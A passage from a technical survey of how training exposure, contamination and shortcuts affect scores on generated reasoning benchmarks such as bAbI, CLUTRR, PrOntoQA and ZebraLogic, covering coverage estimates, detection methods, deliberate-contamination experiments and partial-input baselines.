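| Father- or mother-in-law | spouse's parent |
| Nephew or niece | sibling's child |
| Uncle or aunt | parent's sibling |

Some of these entries are conventions that do not hold in every real family. A model trained on the suite learns them along with the other rules, but a model without that training has to guess them.

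The training data covers the table many times over. Sinha and colleagues used 5,000 training stories for each chain length. They collected paraphrases for 58 two-fact combinations (more than sixteen, mainly because "son" and "daughter" count separately), so each combination would appear in about 86 of the two-fact stories if the generator used them equally often. They also advise against holding out any two-fact combinations, because a model learns from these how any two relationships combine. Solving the longest test stories therefore requires only rules that already appear in the shortest training stories. Only the wording and the length and order of the chains can be new.

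Wording was the harder part for the models of 2019. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues used the same fifth of the paraphrases in training and test. The models that read text had been well behind a network that received the family graph, but now became competitive with it. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the kinship rules but replaced the crowd workers' prose with simple bAbI-style templates. The score of a recurrent network trained and tested on short stories with supporting facts rose from 67% to 96%.

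PrOntoQA uses a single deduction rule, so a model has even less to learn. Its invented words, such as "wumpus" and "zumpus", stop a model from relying on prior knowledge, but a model can still learn from similar questions how to find the next rule in the chain.

A few questions require the model to learn only a list. bAbI's task 20 asks why someone went to a room, and each motive goes with one room. For example, tired people go to the bedroom and bored people go to the garden. A model can't work out these pairs by reasoning, so it has to learn them from examples. Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, trained a language model on a version of bAbI with many more people, places and objects. They dropped task 20 after early experiments because the model memorised the pairs in the training data and could not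 apply them to new motives and rooms.

### A count for bAbI task 1

For the simplest bAbI task, we can estimate how much of the test a training set is likely to cover. *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* counts 200 training stories and 200 test stories, so the official 1,000 training questions work out to five per story. A question follows every two sentences, so the first question in each story comes after only two, as in "Mary moved to the bathroom. John went to the hallway. Where is Mary?"

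There are four people, six places and five verb phrases. Suppose the question is always about someone the story has mentioned, and nobody goes to the place they are already in.

- If two different people move, there are 4 × 3 ways to choose them in order and 6 × 6 ways to choose their destinations. That gives 432 stories with two possible questions each, or 864 problems.
- If the same person moves twice, there are 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 stories with one possible question each.

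There are 984 distinct problems. Each of the two sentences can use any of the five verb phrases, so every problem has 25 wordings, for a total of 24,600.

If a program draws *n* questions at random from *N* equally likely possibilities, the share it draws at least once is about 1 − e^(−*n*/*N*). The table applies this formula to three sizes of training set.

| Two-sentence training questions | Problems covered | Exact wordings covered |
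|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 2,000 | 87% | 8% |
| 20,000 | practically 100% | 56% |

The first row corresponds to the standard training set of 1,000 questions, and the second to the larger set of 10,000. The calculation is simplified, since the real generator may not draw evenly and the first questions make up only a fifth of the task.

Even so, it reveals a weakness in checks that search the training data for exact copies of test items. With 2,000 training questions, such a check would flag about 8% of the two-sentence test questions. It would miss a further 79% that have a semantic duplicate in the training data, with the same people going to the same places in the same order, but with different verbs, such as "travelled" or "journeyed" instead of "moved". Searching for single sentences instead of whole items would almost certainly flag every test item, because there are only 120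 possible sentences and 200 ten-sentence stories would almost certainly contain them all.

For later questions in a story, overlap with the training data depends on what counts as the same problem. The last question follows ten sentences, and ten moves by four people among six places allow about 60 trillion sequences, even before any variation in wording, so almost no test story of that length will have a duplicate in the training data. But the answer depends only on the last sentence that mentions the person in question. That sentence can express only 24 combinations of person and place, and the training set contains all of them many times. A model can get every question right by learning to find that sentence, without having seen any of the full stories.

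### Three degrees of exposure

"The model has seen bAbI" can mean several things, and generating a fresh test set is a remedy for only one of them.

| What the model trained on | Example | Does a fresh test set remove the advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| The published test items | A collection of web text includes the bAbI test files | Yes, if the advantage lies in remembering particular answers |
| New items from the same generator | A developer runs the bAbI code to make more training questions | No, the fresh items are as similar to the training data as the old ones were |
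| The same kind of task | A model practises on another program's stories about who moved where | No, and new names or wording may not remove it either |

The "yes" in the first row needs a qualification for very small tasks. A fresh set of two-sentence questions for task 1 would draw on the same 984 problems as the published set, so a model that had memorized the published questions would see many of them again in different words. Running a generator again also doesn't guarantee new questions. Generators normally take a seed, a number that fixes their random choices, and the same seed with the same settings gives the same questions. The sample code in *Reasoning Gym*, the README of a public library of generators, uses the seed 42. If two people copy that example, one to train a model and the other to test it, they will get the same questions.

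Spiegelhalter and colleagues continued training a language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on new items from the bAbI generator. Before this training, the model scored 54.9% on bAbI with five solved examples in the prompt. They trained one version on many repetitions of the original 1,000 items per task, and another on up to hundreds of thousands of different items per task. To make the varied items, they gave the public bAbI code ten separate worlds, each with its own people, places and objects. The varied items worked much better for the same amount of training text, on a test that contained only names absent from the training data.

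So models still benefit from practice when only the names change. New names do rule out the possibility that a high score comes from associating particular names with particular answers. The improvement on unfamiliar names is evidence that the model learned something general about how to answer bAbI questions, but not that it can track people and objects in a news report, where the sentences are far less regular.

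When a model has trained on a similar task from another source, it is hard to separate contamination from ordinary learning. Almost any large collection of English contains stories in which people move around and pick things up, and training on these stories is not considered contamination. If a program generates millions of short passages about moving objects, each with a question about where something ended up, that text is much closer to the test, though it may not share a sentence with it.

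### Which routes into training data are documented

Researchers have openly used CLUTRR and similar benchmarks as training data. *LogicPro* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared a new collection of training problems with seven existing ones, which included CLUTRR, RuleTaker and ProofWriter but not PrOntoQA. RuleTaker and ProofWriter are similar to PrOntoQA in that their problems give facts and rules in simple English, and the model must work out what follows. The researchers mixed each collection with more general training data and fine-tuned four Qwen and Llama models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on each mixture.

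This documents the training data only for the versions that Jiang and colleagues trained themselves, not for the original Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had released earlier. Similarly, Spiegelhalter and colleagues document that they trained SmolLM2 on bAbI, but not that its developers had done so.

Copies of the data are also publicly available. One dataset on Hugging Face, *babilong train 5k samples*, contains the familiar bAbI stories about Sandra, Daniel, Mary and John, and is labelled as training data in its name. Instruction-tuning collections, which developers use to train a model on many existing tasks rewritten as instructions and answers, are another plausible route, since bAbI's short questions and one-word answers need hardly any rewriting. If a developer names the collection, readers can check its task list for bAbI, but otherwise bAbI's inclusion is only a possibility.

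#### Libraries of generators

Since 2025, much of the interest in generated problems has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The method needs many problems with checkable answers, which a generator provides.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 generators for this purpose. Most of them, such as those for sudokus, algebra problems and mazes, have little to do with the three suites, but one is called family_relationships, and a logic category includes puzzles about who is lying. The library's README lists projects that build on it, including Nemotron 3 Super, a language model from the chip company NVIDIA, and two NVIDIA projects on reinforcement learning, ProRL and BroRL. The list is good evidence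 that major developers have used the library, but it doesn't specify which generators each project used, so it can't establish that Nemotron 3 Super was trained on family relationships, let alone on CLUTRR.

Under the assumptions of the bAbI count, about 80 of 2,000 two-sentence questions would repeat an earlier one word for word, and far more would repeat an earlier problem in other words. Generators with larger numbers or longer puzzles can produce many more distinct questions. Stojanovski and colleagues write that the library removes concerns about memorisation because no two generated items are identical, which is too strong as a general claim about generators. Even when every item is new, a model can become familiar with the type of problem, and that familiarity is enough to raise its score on a test of the same type.

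A library like this also makes exposure harder to trace. In their experiments, Stojanovski and colleagues generated problems during training. Unless someone saves those problems, there is no file of training questions to search afterwards, only the code and its settings.

The other large library, Reasoning Core, comes closer to the old suites. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) presented its first version as a source of problems for reinforcement learning, with a "virtually infinite supply of novel training instances". They wanted fewer puzzles and more general tasks in areas such as logic and planning. By August 2026, the library had grown to 50 generators, and Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) had adapted it for ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns from questions with their correct answers. They also released about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of generated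 problems.

Several of its generators practise skills that the three suites test:

- In reference_tracking, people and objects change places, some sentences use pronouns, and the question is where something ended up. This resembles several bAbI tasks.
- The task multistep_nli gives a set of facts and rules and asks whether a conclusion follows, contradicts them or remains unknown. It controls the number of proof steps, much as PrOntoQA does.
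- In qualitative_reasoning, the solver combines relations such as "north of" or "before" with the help of composition tables. The relations differ from CLUTRR's, but the method is the same.

A model trained on Reasoning Core would have practised the same kinds of tasks as bAbI, CLUTRR and PrOntoQA, even though Reasoning Core is not a copy of them. Reporting the model's bAbI score as untrained performance would be misleading.

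Sileo and colleagues set a useful example by stating that none of their library's generators reproduces or adapts the tasks they used to develop it. Those tasks came from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. The statement does not cover the other BBH tasks, which they kept for the final test and which are closer in kind to what the library generates, but readers can tell which tasks it does cover. A similar statement about bAbI, CLUTRR and PrOntoQA would answer most questions about exposure in a sentence or two.

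They also audited other libraries and confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks, including a checker that gave full marks to any non-blank answer. A model can learn such faults in training, just as it can learn StepGame's wrong labels.

#### Models with closed training data

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models, though they can for models with open training data, such as Olmo 3. bAbI has been public since 2015 and CLUTRR since 2019, so a large collection of web text very likely contains some copy or discussion of them. But their availability alone is not enough to determine whether a particular model was trained on the test items, how often they appeared in its training data, or whether its developers filtered them out.

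A high score does not show whether a model was trained on bAbI either, because a strong model may be able to find the last sentence about Mary without that training and get the same score as a model that had it. If the developer of a closed model has not said whether bAbI was in the training data, the evidence shows only that exposure is possible and its extent unknown.

### When learning the task becomes a fault of measurement

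One could reply that learning from examples is not cheating. bAbI comes with training questions that models are meant to learn from, and researchers can generate more to find out how many examples a model needs. Someone who practises long division and then passes a test on it has learned long division. If a developer wants a model that can track objects or work out family relationships, training it on those tasks is a sensible way to get one.

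Practice on generated problems may also improve performance on other tests. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems and then tested them on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Sileo and colleagues replaced a fifth of a 3-billion-parameter model's training data with problems from Reasoning Core. Its score on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, rose from 33.1 to 41.7, while three other reasoning scores rose by less than two points each. These gains are evidence that such training does more than prepare models for similar questions, though the gains are uneven and the models are small by current standards.

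The reply defends the training, but whether it also defends the score depends on what the score is used to claim. A report that a model learned bAbI from 10,000 examples per task describes an ordinary result. A claim that the same model can reason about a short text without special training is false, even if the training was legitimate. The error is in how the test is described, and it can occur even when the training data contains no test items and nobody intends to mislead.

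Overlap between training and test data can also distort comparisons between models. Jiang and colleagues tested all their fine-tuned models on LogicBench, which was also one of the seven training collections. The models trained on LogicBench data scored between 93% and 97%, and none of the others scored above 82%. They marked the high scores with an asterisk to indicate that the training and test data came from the same distribution. Without the asterisk, a reader could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference in general logical ability.

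Undetected bAbI questions in a model's training data can also invalidate claims about how few examples it needs to learn a task, because bAbI scores depend heavily on the number of training examples. Suppose a language model had already seen 9,000 bAbI questions per task in its general training data, and a researcher then fine-tuned it on the official 1,000. The researcher would report an impressive result from 1,000 examples per task when the model had actually trained on 10,000.

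## Detecting contamination and measuring how much it raised a score

An assessor can check whether a model has trained on bAbI by searching its training data or testing its behaviour. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods this way and compiles 566 reports of contamination that researchers had found or ruled out. Searching is the natural first step when the data is open, because it gives more direct evidence. But most of these methods suit tests whose questions differ a good deal from one another, and they can mislead when thousands of legitimate items share one template.

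### Searching for shared word sequences

Researchers usually check for contamination by searching for a run of text that appears in both a test item and the training data. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This assumes that unrelated texts rarely share such a run by accident.

In bAbI, test stories often match training text by accident. This can happen in task 1 even when a corpus contains the official training questions but none of the test questions. The task has 120 possible sentences, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. Excluding the 600 pairs in which someone goes to the place they are already in leaves 13,800, each about 50 characters long. Adding a question about one of the four people ("Where is Mary?") gives 55,200 combinations of about 13 words each. A ten-sentence test story contains five of these combinations, so it has five chances of an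 accidental match.

| Training questions in the corpus | Unleaked test stories flagged by a 13-word search | Flagged by a 50-character search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 97% |

The figures are rough because they assume the generator samples uniformly. Such matches show that the corpus contains bAbI-like text, but not that it contains the test set.

For a generated test, the assessor can measure false alarms by creating a few hundred new items with an unused seed and running the same search on them. If the published test items match no more often than the new ones, shared templates are enough to explain the matches. For bAbI the comparison is only approximate, because the public code can't reproduce the original dataset exactly.

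Word searches also miss a lot of contamination. Changing one verb is enough to break a 13-word run in bAbI. In PrOntoQA, renaming the wumpuses and zumpuses removes most of the shared text but leaves the proof unchanged. CLUTRR produces both false matches and missed ones. A long phrase from a crowd worker's template matches in every story that uses it, even if the families differ, while the same family described with other templates may not match at all.

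### Embedding search with a judge model

A search by meaning can find duplicates that share few words. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The assessor retrieves the training examples closest to each test item and uses a language model to check whether they pose the same problem.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this method on Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They searched 1% of the text from its general training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For two programming benchmarks, they took 100 close matches per test item from each training dataset and had a version of Google's Gemini 3 judge them. A stronger version rechecked the pairs the first accepted. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short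 Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces.

To check the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same problem. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs. It also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. At that upper rate, 100 unrelated candidates would produce about five false duplicates, enough to make almost any test item look contaminated. The second check reduces that risk. About 40% of the MBPP candidates were also duplicates, far more than such errors could produce.

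They then applied developers' standard filters to the confirmed duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. These percentages may not apply to templated stories. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm that solves them. Duplicates of a bAbI story would share much more of their wording, so a filter would probably remove more of them, along with many stories that aren't duplicates.

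The bigger difficulty with bAbI is deciding what the judge should count as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By that standard, nearly every question in task 1 duplicates every other, because the same method answers them all. If the moves must match as well, hardly any of the longer stories have a duplicate. An assessor could therefore report almost total contamination or almost none for the same corpus. The limit of 100 candidates is also a problem, because thousands of similar stories may push a true copy out of the top 100 if its format differs slightly.

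*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines exact matching, near-duplicate search and an assessment of meaning. It compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including cipher puzzles. It adds the rules to each puzzle's question, because without them nobody could tell whether two puzzles pose the same problem. But puzzles that use the same cipher then share a long passage, which makes false alarms more likely in the exact matching.

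### The copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data

The search of Olmo 3's training data also covered ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives clues about a row of houses, such as who lives next to the cat owner, and the solver must work out who has what. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in the reinforcement learning data, and of 70% or more of those with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger. They checked only the ten closest training examples for each puzzle, so the true share could be higher. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. A 13-word search finds exact copies easily, so the cause was probably a gap in what the developers filtered rather than a weakness of the method.

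The copies seem to have raised the score only a little. According to the developers' figures, the model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised training, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the data for the middle stage, so they attribute its gain to better logical reasoning. They think the last 4.5 points probably came from the copies, but this is a guess, because the last stage also included many other problems. The model had trained on half the test and still got about two thirds of it wrong, so an assessor can't assume that a model will answer every copied item correctly.

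Neither this search nor the list of contaminated corpora compiled by Sainz and colleagues covers bAbI, CLUTRR or PrOntoQA. The list does include SCAN, another generated suite, which tests turning short commands into sequences of actions. Contributors reported SCAN test items in three large collections of training text, so generated test files do end up in training data, though the list counts any share above zero. How much of the three suites any particular corpus contains is still unknown, and the ZebraLogic figure can't be used as an estimate. Olmo 3's data is public, so it could be searched directly for all three.

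### Memorisation tests on closed models

If the training data is not public, the assessor can test whether the model has memorized the test items. The simplest way is to give the model the beginning of an item and check whether it produces the rest word for word.

Templates make this check easy to pass by luck. After "Mary moved to the bathroom. John went to the", a model picking at random among the six places has a one in six chance of being right. The chance of guessing a whole sentence is about 1 in 120, and the chance of guessing three in a row is about 1 in 1.7 million. A long exact continuation is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, but a single correct sentence is almost no evidence. The assessor can again use newly generated items for comparison. A model that completes these as well as the published ones has learned the template, which it could have done without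 training on the test items.

A model may have learned from a test item without being able to recite it, so failing a memory test doesn't rule out contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues also point out that tests based on matching text are unlikely to detect semantic duplicates.

Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. One compares the probability of the test items in their published order with their probability in shuffled orders. A model trained on the test file may assign a higher probability to the published order. This test suits generated benchmarks unusually well because the generator draws its stories at random, so nothing in their content makes one order more likely than another. Training on other items from the same generator wouldn't cause a false positive either. The test requires access to the probabilities, which many closed services don't provide,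 and it fails if the developer shuffled the items before training.

### Comparison with rewritten items

An assessor can also change the items and see whether the score drops. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, did this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, if one of two people says "We are both knaves", the speaker must be a knave, because a knight could not truthfully say it, and the other must be a knight, because the statement is false. Their generator can replace all or part of one statement so that the answer changes but the difficulty stays about the same, and then computes the new answer.

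Their memorisation score is

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 40 of those 90 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency is 40/90, and its memorisation score is 0.5. The score is simply the share of all puzzles that the model got right in the original and wrong in the altered version.

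Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 200 two-person puzzles and 1,000 puzzles of each size from three to eight people. GPT-4o-mini got nearly all of its training puzzles right. On eight-person training puzzles, memorisation scores reached about 0.5.

A model can get a positive memorisation score without having memorised anything. If it reasons its way to the right answer 70% of the time on both original and altered puzzles, it will solve 70% of the originals and fail on 30% of those after the change, giving a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The highest score such a model can get is 0.25, at 50% accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is hard to explain by unreliable reasoning alone. Xie and colleagues also found higher scores on training puzzles than on test puzzles, as one would expect if the models had memorised some of the training puzzles.

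The memorisation score also depends on how the puzzles are changed. When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the fine-tuned models got almost everything wrong, and Llama's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. The researchers suspect that the models kept treating knights as truthful despite the new rule. A model that had never seen any of the puzzles could also fail to follow an unfamiliar rule in this way.

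#### Memorising and learning at the same time

The same models also got better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved their results on puzzles with other numbers. As Llama trained, it memorised more puzzles, but a smaller share of its correct answers failed when the puzzle was changed. GPT-4o-mini scored close to zero on eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them with answers but no reasoning steps, it solved 52% of new ones. Guessing would almost never succeed, because eight people allow 256 combinations of knights and knaves.

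Xie and colleagues also examined Llama's internal activity for signs of learning. After fine-tuning, they could tell from this activity, with almost perfect accuracy, whether a statement about a puzzle was true. They were much less accurate before fine-tuning. They also trained models on answers that were all partly wrong. Llama still improved on new puzzles, which it can't have done by recalling the answers. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve when all the answers were partly wrong, but did when no more than half were wrong.

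A model with a high memorisation score may also have learned to reason. Xie and colleagues could predict only moderately well which puzzles a model had solved by memory and which by reasoning. They tested small models from 2024, and the mix of memory and reasoning may differ in larger ones.

#### When rewriting hides contamination

A score that doesn't drop on rewritten items doesn't prove that the data is clean either. Many researchers compare questions published before a model's training data ends with questions published afterwards, and treat a drop as a sign of contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models did no worse on questions from later papers, and on average they did 2.2 points better. When models instead had to fill in words blanked out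 of the abstracts of such papers, most results were worse for the later papers. On one set of mathematics papers, three models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

The models had the same exposure to the papers in both cases, so whether that exposure was detectable depended on the form of the question. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The original problems produced a drop, but versions rewritten by a language model did not, even though the solutions were unchanged.

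The first result could also mean that having read a paper helps little with a hard question based on it. Exposure would then not have inflated the model's score. The comparison by date is of little use for bAbI, because the suite is older than all current language models.

### How much duplicates raise a score

The most direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to contaminate a model deliberately. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves. A model that improves only on the half it saw has probably memorised answers, while one that also improves on the unseen half has learned something about the task. They also tested the model on a related control benchmark to see whether the gain carried over.

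The researchers used three benchmarks: ZebraLogic, MBPP and a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR. For each MuSR mystery, a program lays out the clues as a tree of facts and a language model turns them into a long story. The solver has to decide which of two suspects is the murderer. To make semantic duplicates, the researchers wrote a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing the clues about the innocent suspect. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced the categories, for instance with shapes instead of colours. The table gives the starting score under "unseen".

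| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | New stories, same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MuSR | New stories, innocent suspect's clues changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
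| ZebraLogic | Reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, shuffled, new categories | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on 125 MuSR mysteries raised the score by about 20 points whether or not the model had seen the particular mystery, so the model can't have got this gain by remembering answers. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates had almost no effect. The model may have learned how to approach these mysteries from the worked solutions in its training data, which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions, the fine-tuned models reached only 81% to 83%.

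On ZebraLogic, by contrast, exact copies helped more with the seen puzzles than with the unseen ones, and reworded puzzles gave no clear gain. Combining all three changes made the model worse, possibly because it moved both the puzzles and their worked solutions too far from their original form. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data, so the experiment had no uncontaminated half for comparison.

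Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" if it extends to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains on MuSR and ZebraLogic are shallow rests on weak controls, as they acknowledge. The control for MuSR was True Detective, a set of difficult mysteries on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing gets about 24%, so a model that had become somewhat better at solving mysteries might still have shown no improvement. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, whose school science questions have little to do with grid puzzles. MBPP had the best control, HumanEval, another set of Python problems on which the model scored well above chance. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. The experiments are good evidence that duplicates raise scores on unseen items, but much weaker evidence that the gains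 don't extend to related benchmarks.

#### Smaller doses

Real training data contains far fewer duplicates than these experiments used. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples and, separately, on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates did better on the other 125 mysteries than those trained without them.

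| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The gain is 10 or 11 points for each model. Olmo 3's gain is partly because the version without duplicates got worse in the second half of training. The two versions were level after five passes. Exact copies led to much more memorisation in the Qwen models, which scored 99% and 100% on the mysteries they had copies of.

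Spiesberger and colleagues describe this dose as realistic, but it comes from short Python exercises, which are common on the web. They found no duplicates of MuSR when they searched Olmo 3's data. All 125 mysteries also had duplicates at once, so 5% of the training examples were about MuSR. For bAbI, the dose could range from a few files to the millions of items a developer could generate in an afternoon.

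### Giving every model the same practice

An assessor who can't find out how much each model was trained on the test task can try to make the amount equal. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) propose fine-tuning all the models on the same task data before comparing them. They regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers allowed for everyone rather than banning.

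Researchers tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After that, the newer models had no detectable advantage. Models trained with more compute still did better, so the fine-tuning hadn't simply erased all differences between models. Rankings on GSM8K shifted by an average of 7.7 places, and one model moved 21 places.

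Two further experiments support the explanation given by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. In the first, they reproduced the newer models' lead by giving some of the older models extra practice, then removed it by giving all the models more. In the second, they took two tests on which newer models had no advantage, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and rewrote the questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. The newer models then scored higher than the older ones. Since the content was the same, the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than memorised these particular ones.

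The correction worked better on some benchmarks than on others. On MuSR, which the makers of a popular leaderboard had chosen partly because it was too new to be contaminated, newer models' lead vanished after all models trained on the same practice questions. The lead shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, perhaps because the practice questions had a different format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that constantly refreshing a benchmark may not solve the problem either.

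Giving every model the same practice before a test is often hard because there isn't enough practice material, but generated suites can supply it. bAbI is already saturated for models that train on 10,000 examples per task, so equal practice would probably put every serious model at the ceiling and leave no differences to compare. The method would be more informative for CLUTRR, where an assessor could let all the models practise on short chains of relationships and then test them on long ones. The scores would show how well each model does after the same preparation, but they wouldn't show what it could do before.

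Assessors can fine-tune a closed model only if its company offers a fine-tuning service, as OpenAI did when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Otherwise, they can only put the same solved examples into every model's prompt, which gives a model far less exposure to the task than a developer can provide in training.

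## Checking whether a model can score well without the intended reasoning

A model can score well on items it has never seen without doing the intended reasoning if it learns a shortcut, which is a pattern in the data that gives an easier way to reach the right answers. Generated benchmarks are prone to shortcuts because the program makes the same kinds of random choice in every item, and a model trained on thousands of items can learn the resulting regularities.

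### How correct items give away their answers

A shortcut can exist even if every stored answer is right. One common cause is an uneven spread of answers, with some occurring much more often than others. In bAbI's counting task, task 7, the questions differ only in the person's name. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained a model on these questions with scrambled passages, and it still got 48% right. The name doesn't help a model count objects, so a single answer probably accounts for about half of the questions.

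Sentence order can also reveal answers. In task 1, always naming the last place in the story, regardless of the question, scores much higher than the 17% expected from guessing among six places. If the generator picks people and places at random and then asks about anyone the story has mentioned, the question will often be about the last person who moved, especially early in the story when few people have appeared. Under these assumptions, I calculate that naming the last place is right for about 69% of first questions, 39% of fifth questions and 48% overall. Kaushik and Lipton's model scored 53% on this task without usable questions.

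A model can sometimes answer from the question alone. If it has memorised which motive goes with which room in bAbI task 20, it can explain why John went to the bedroom without reading the story. In CLUTRR, a first name usually shows whether the answer should be a male or female term, such as "brother" or "sister", which rules out about half of the 22 kinship terms.

A model can also score well by counting words. PrOntoQA's decoy sentences block one shortcut, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found another in the six-step version they used. In one item, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, but only the vumpus branch leads to the answer. Two further categories or properties follow from being a vumpus and one from being a lorpus, so the passage mentions vumpuses more often. Choosing the most-mentioned option at every fork solves every item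 in the dataset. A model that does this still has to follow the chain, but it doesn't have to work out which branch leads to the property in question.

### Running a partial-input baseline

A partial-input baseline is the score of a model that sees only part of each item. Kaushik and Lipton's procedure leaves the model unchanged and alters the data:

1. For a passage-only baseline, keep each passage with its answer but replace the question with one from a random other item. For a question-only baseline, keep the question and randomise the passage.
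2. Train the model on the altered training items.
3. Test it on test items altered in the same way, and compare the result with that of the same model trained and tested on intact items.

They applied this to all 20 bAbI tasks with a Key-Value Memory Network, a later network related to the one Weston and colleagues used. The last column of the table shows an adjustment explained below.

| Task | Full item | Question only | Passage only | Share of gap closed |
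|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 One supporting fact | 100% | 18% | 53% | 100% |
| 2 Two supporting facts | 100% | 17% | 86% | 100% |
| 3 Three supporting facts | 39% | 22% | 60% | below 0 |
| 4 Word order | 100% | 22% | 59% | 100% |
| 5 Who gave what to whom | 99% | 34% | 31% | 98% |
| 6 Yes or no | 100% | 50% | 48% | 100% |
| 7 Counting | 94% | 48% | 85% | 60% |
| 8 Lists | 97% | 34% | 79% | 86% |
| 9 Negation | 99% | 64% | 63% | 97% |
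| 10 Uncertainty | 98% | 44% | 47% | 96% |
| 11 Pronouns | 94% | 17% | 71% | 79% |
| 12 Two people at once | 100% | 15% | 74% | 100% |
| 13 "They" | 94% | 18% | 94% | 0% |
| 14 Time | 96% | 18% | 50% | 92% |
| 15 Deduction | 100% | 34% | 64% | 100% |
| 16 Induction | 48% | 26% | 47% | 2% |
| 17 Position | 57% | 48% | 48% | 17% |
| 18 Size | 93% | 91% | 53% | 22% |
| 19 Path finding | 30% | 10% | 21% | 11% |
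| 20 Motives | 100% | 70% | 100% | undefined |

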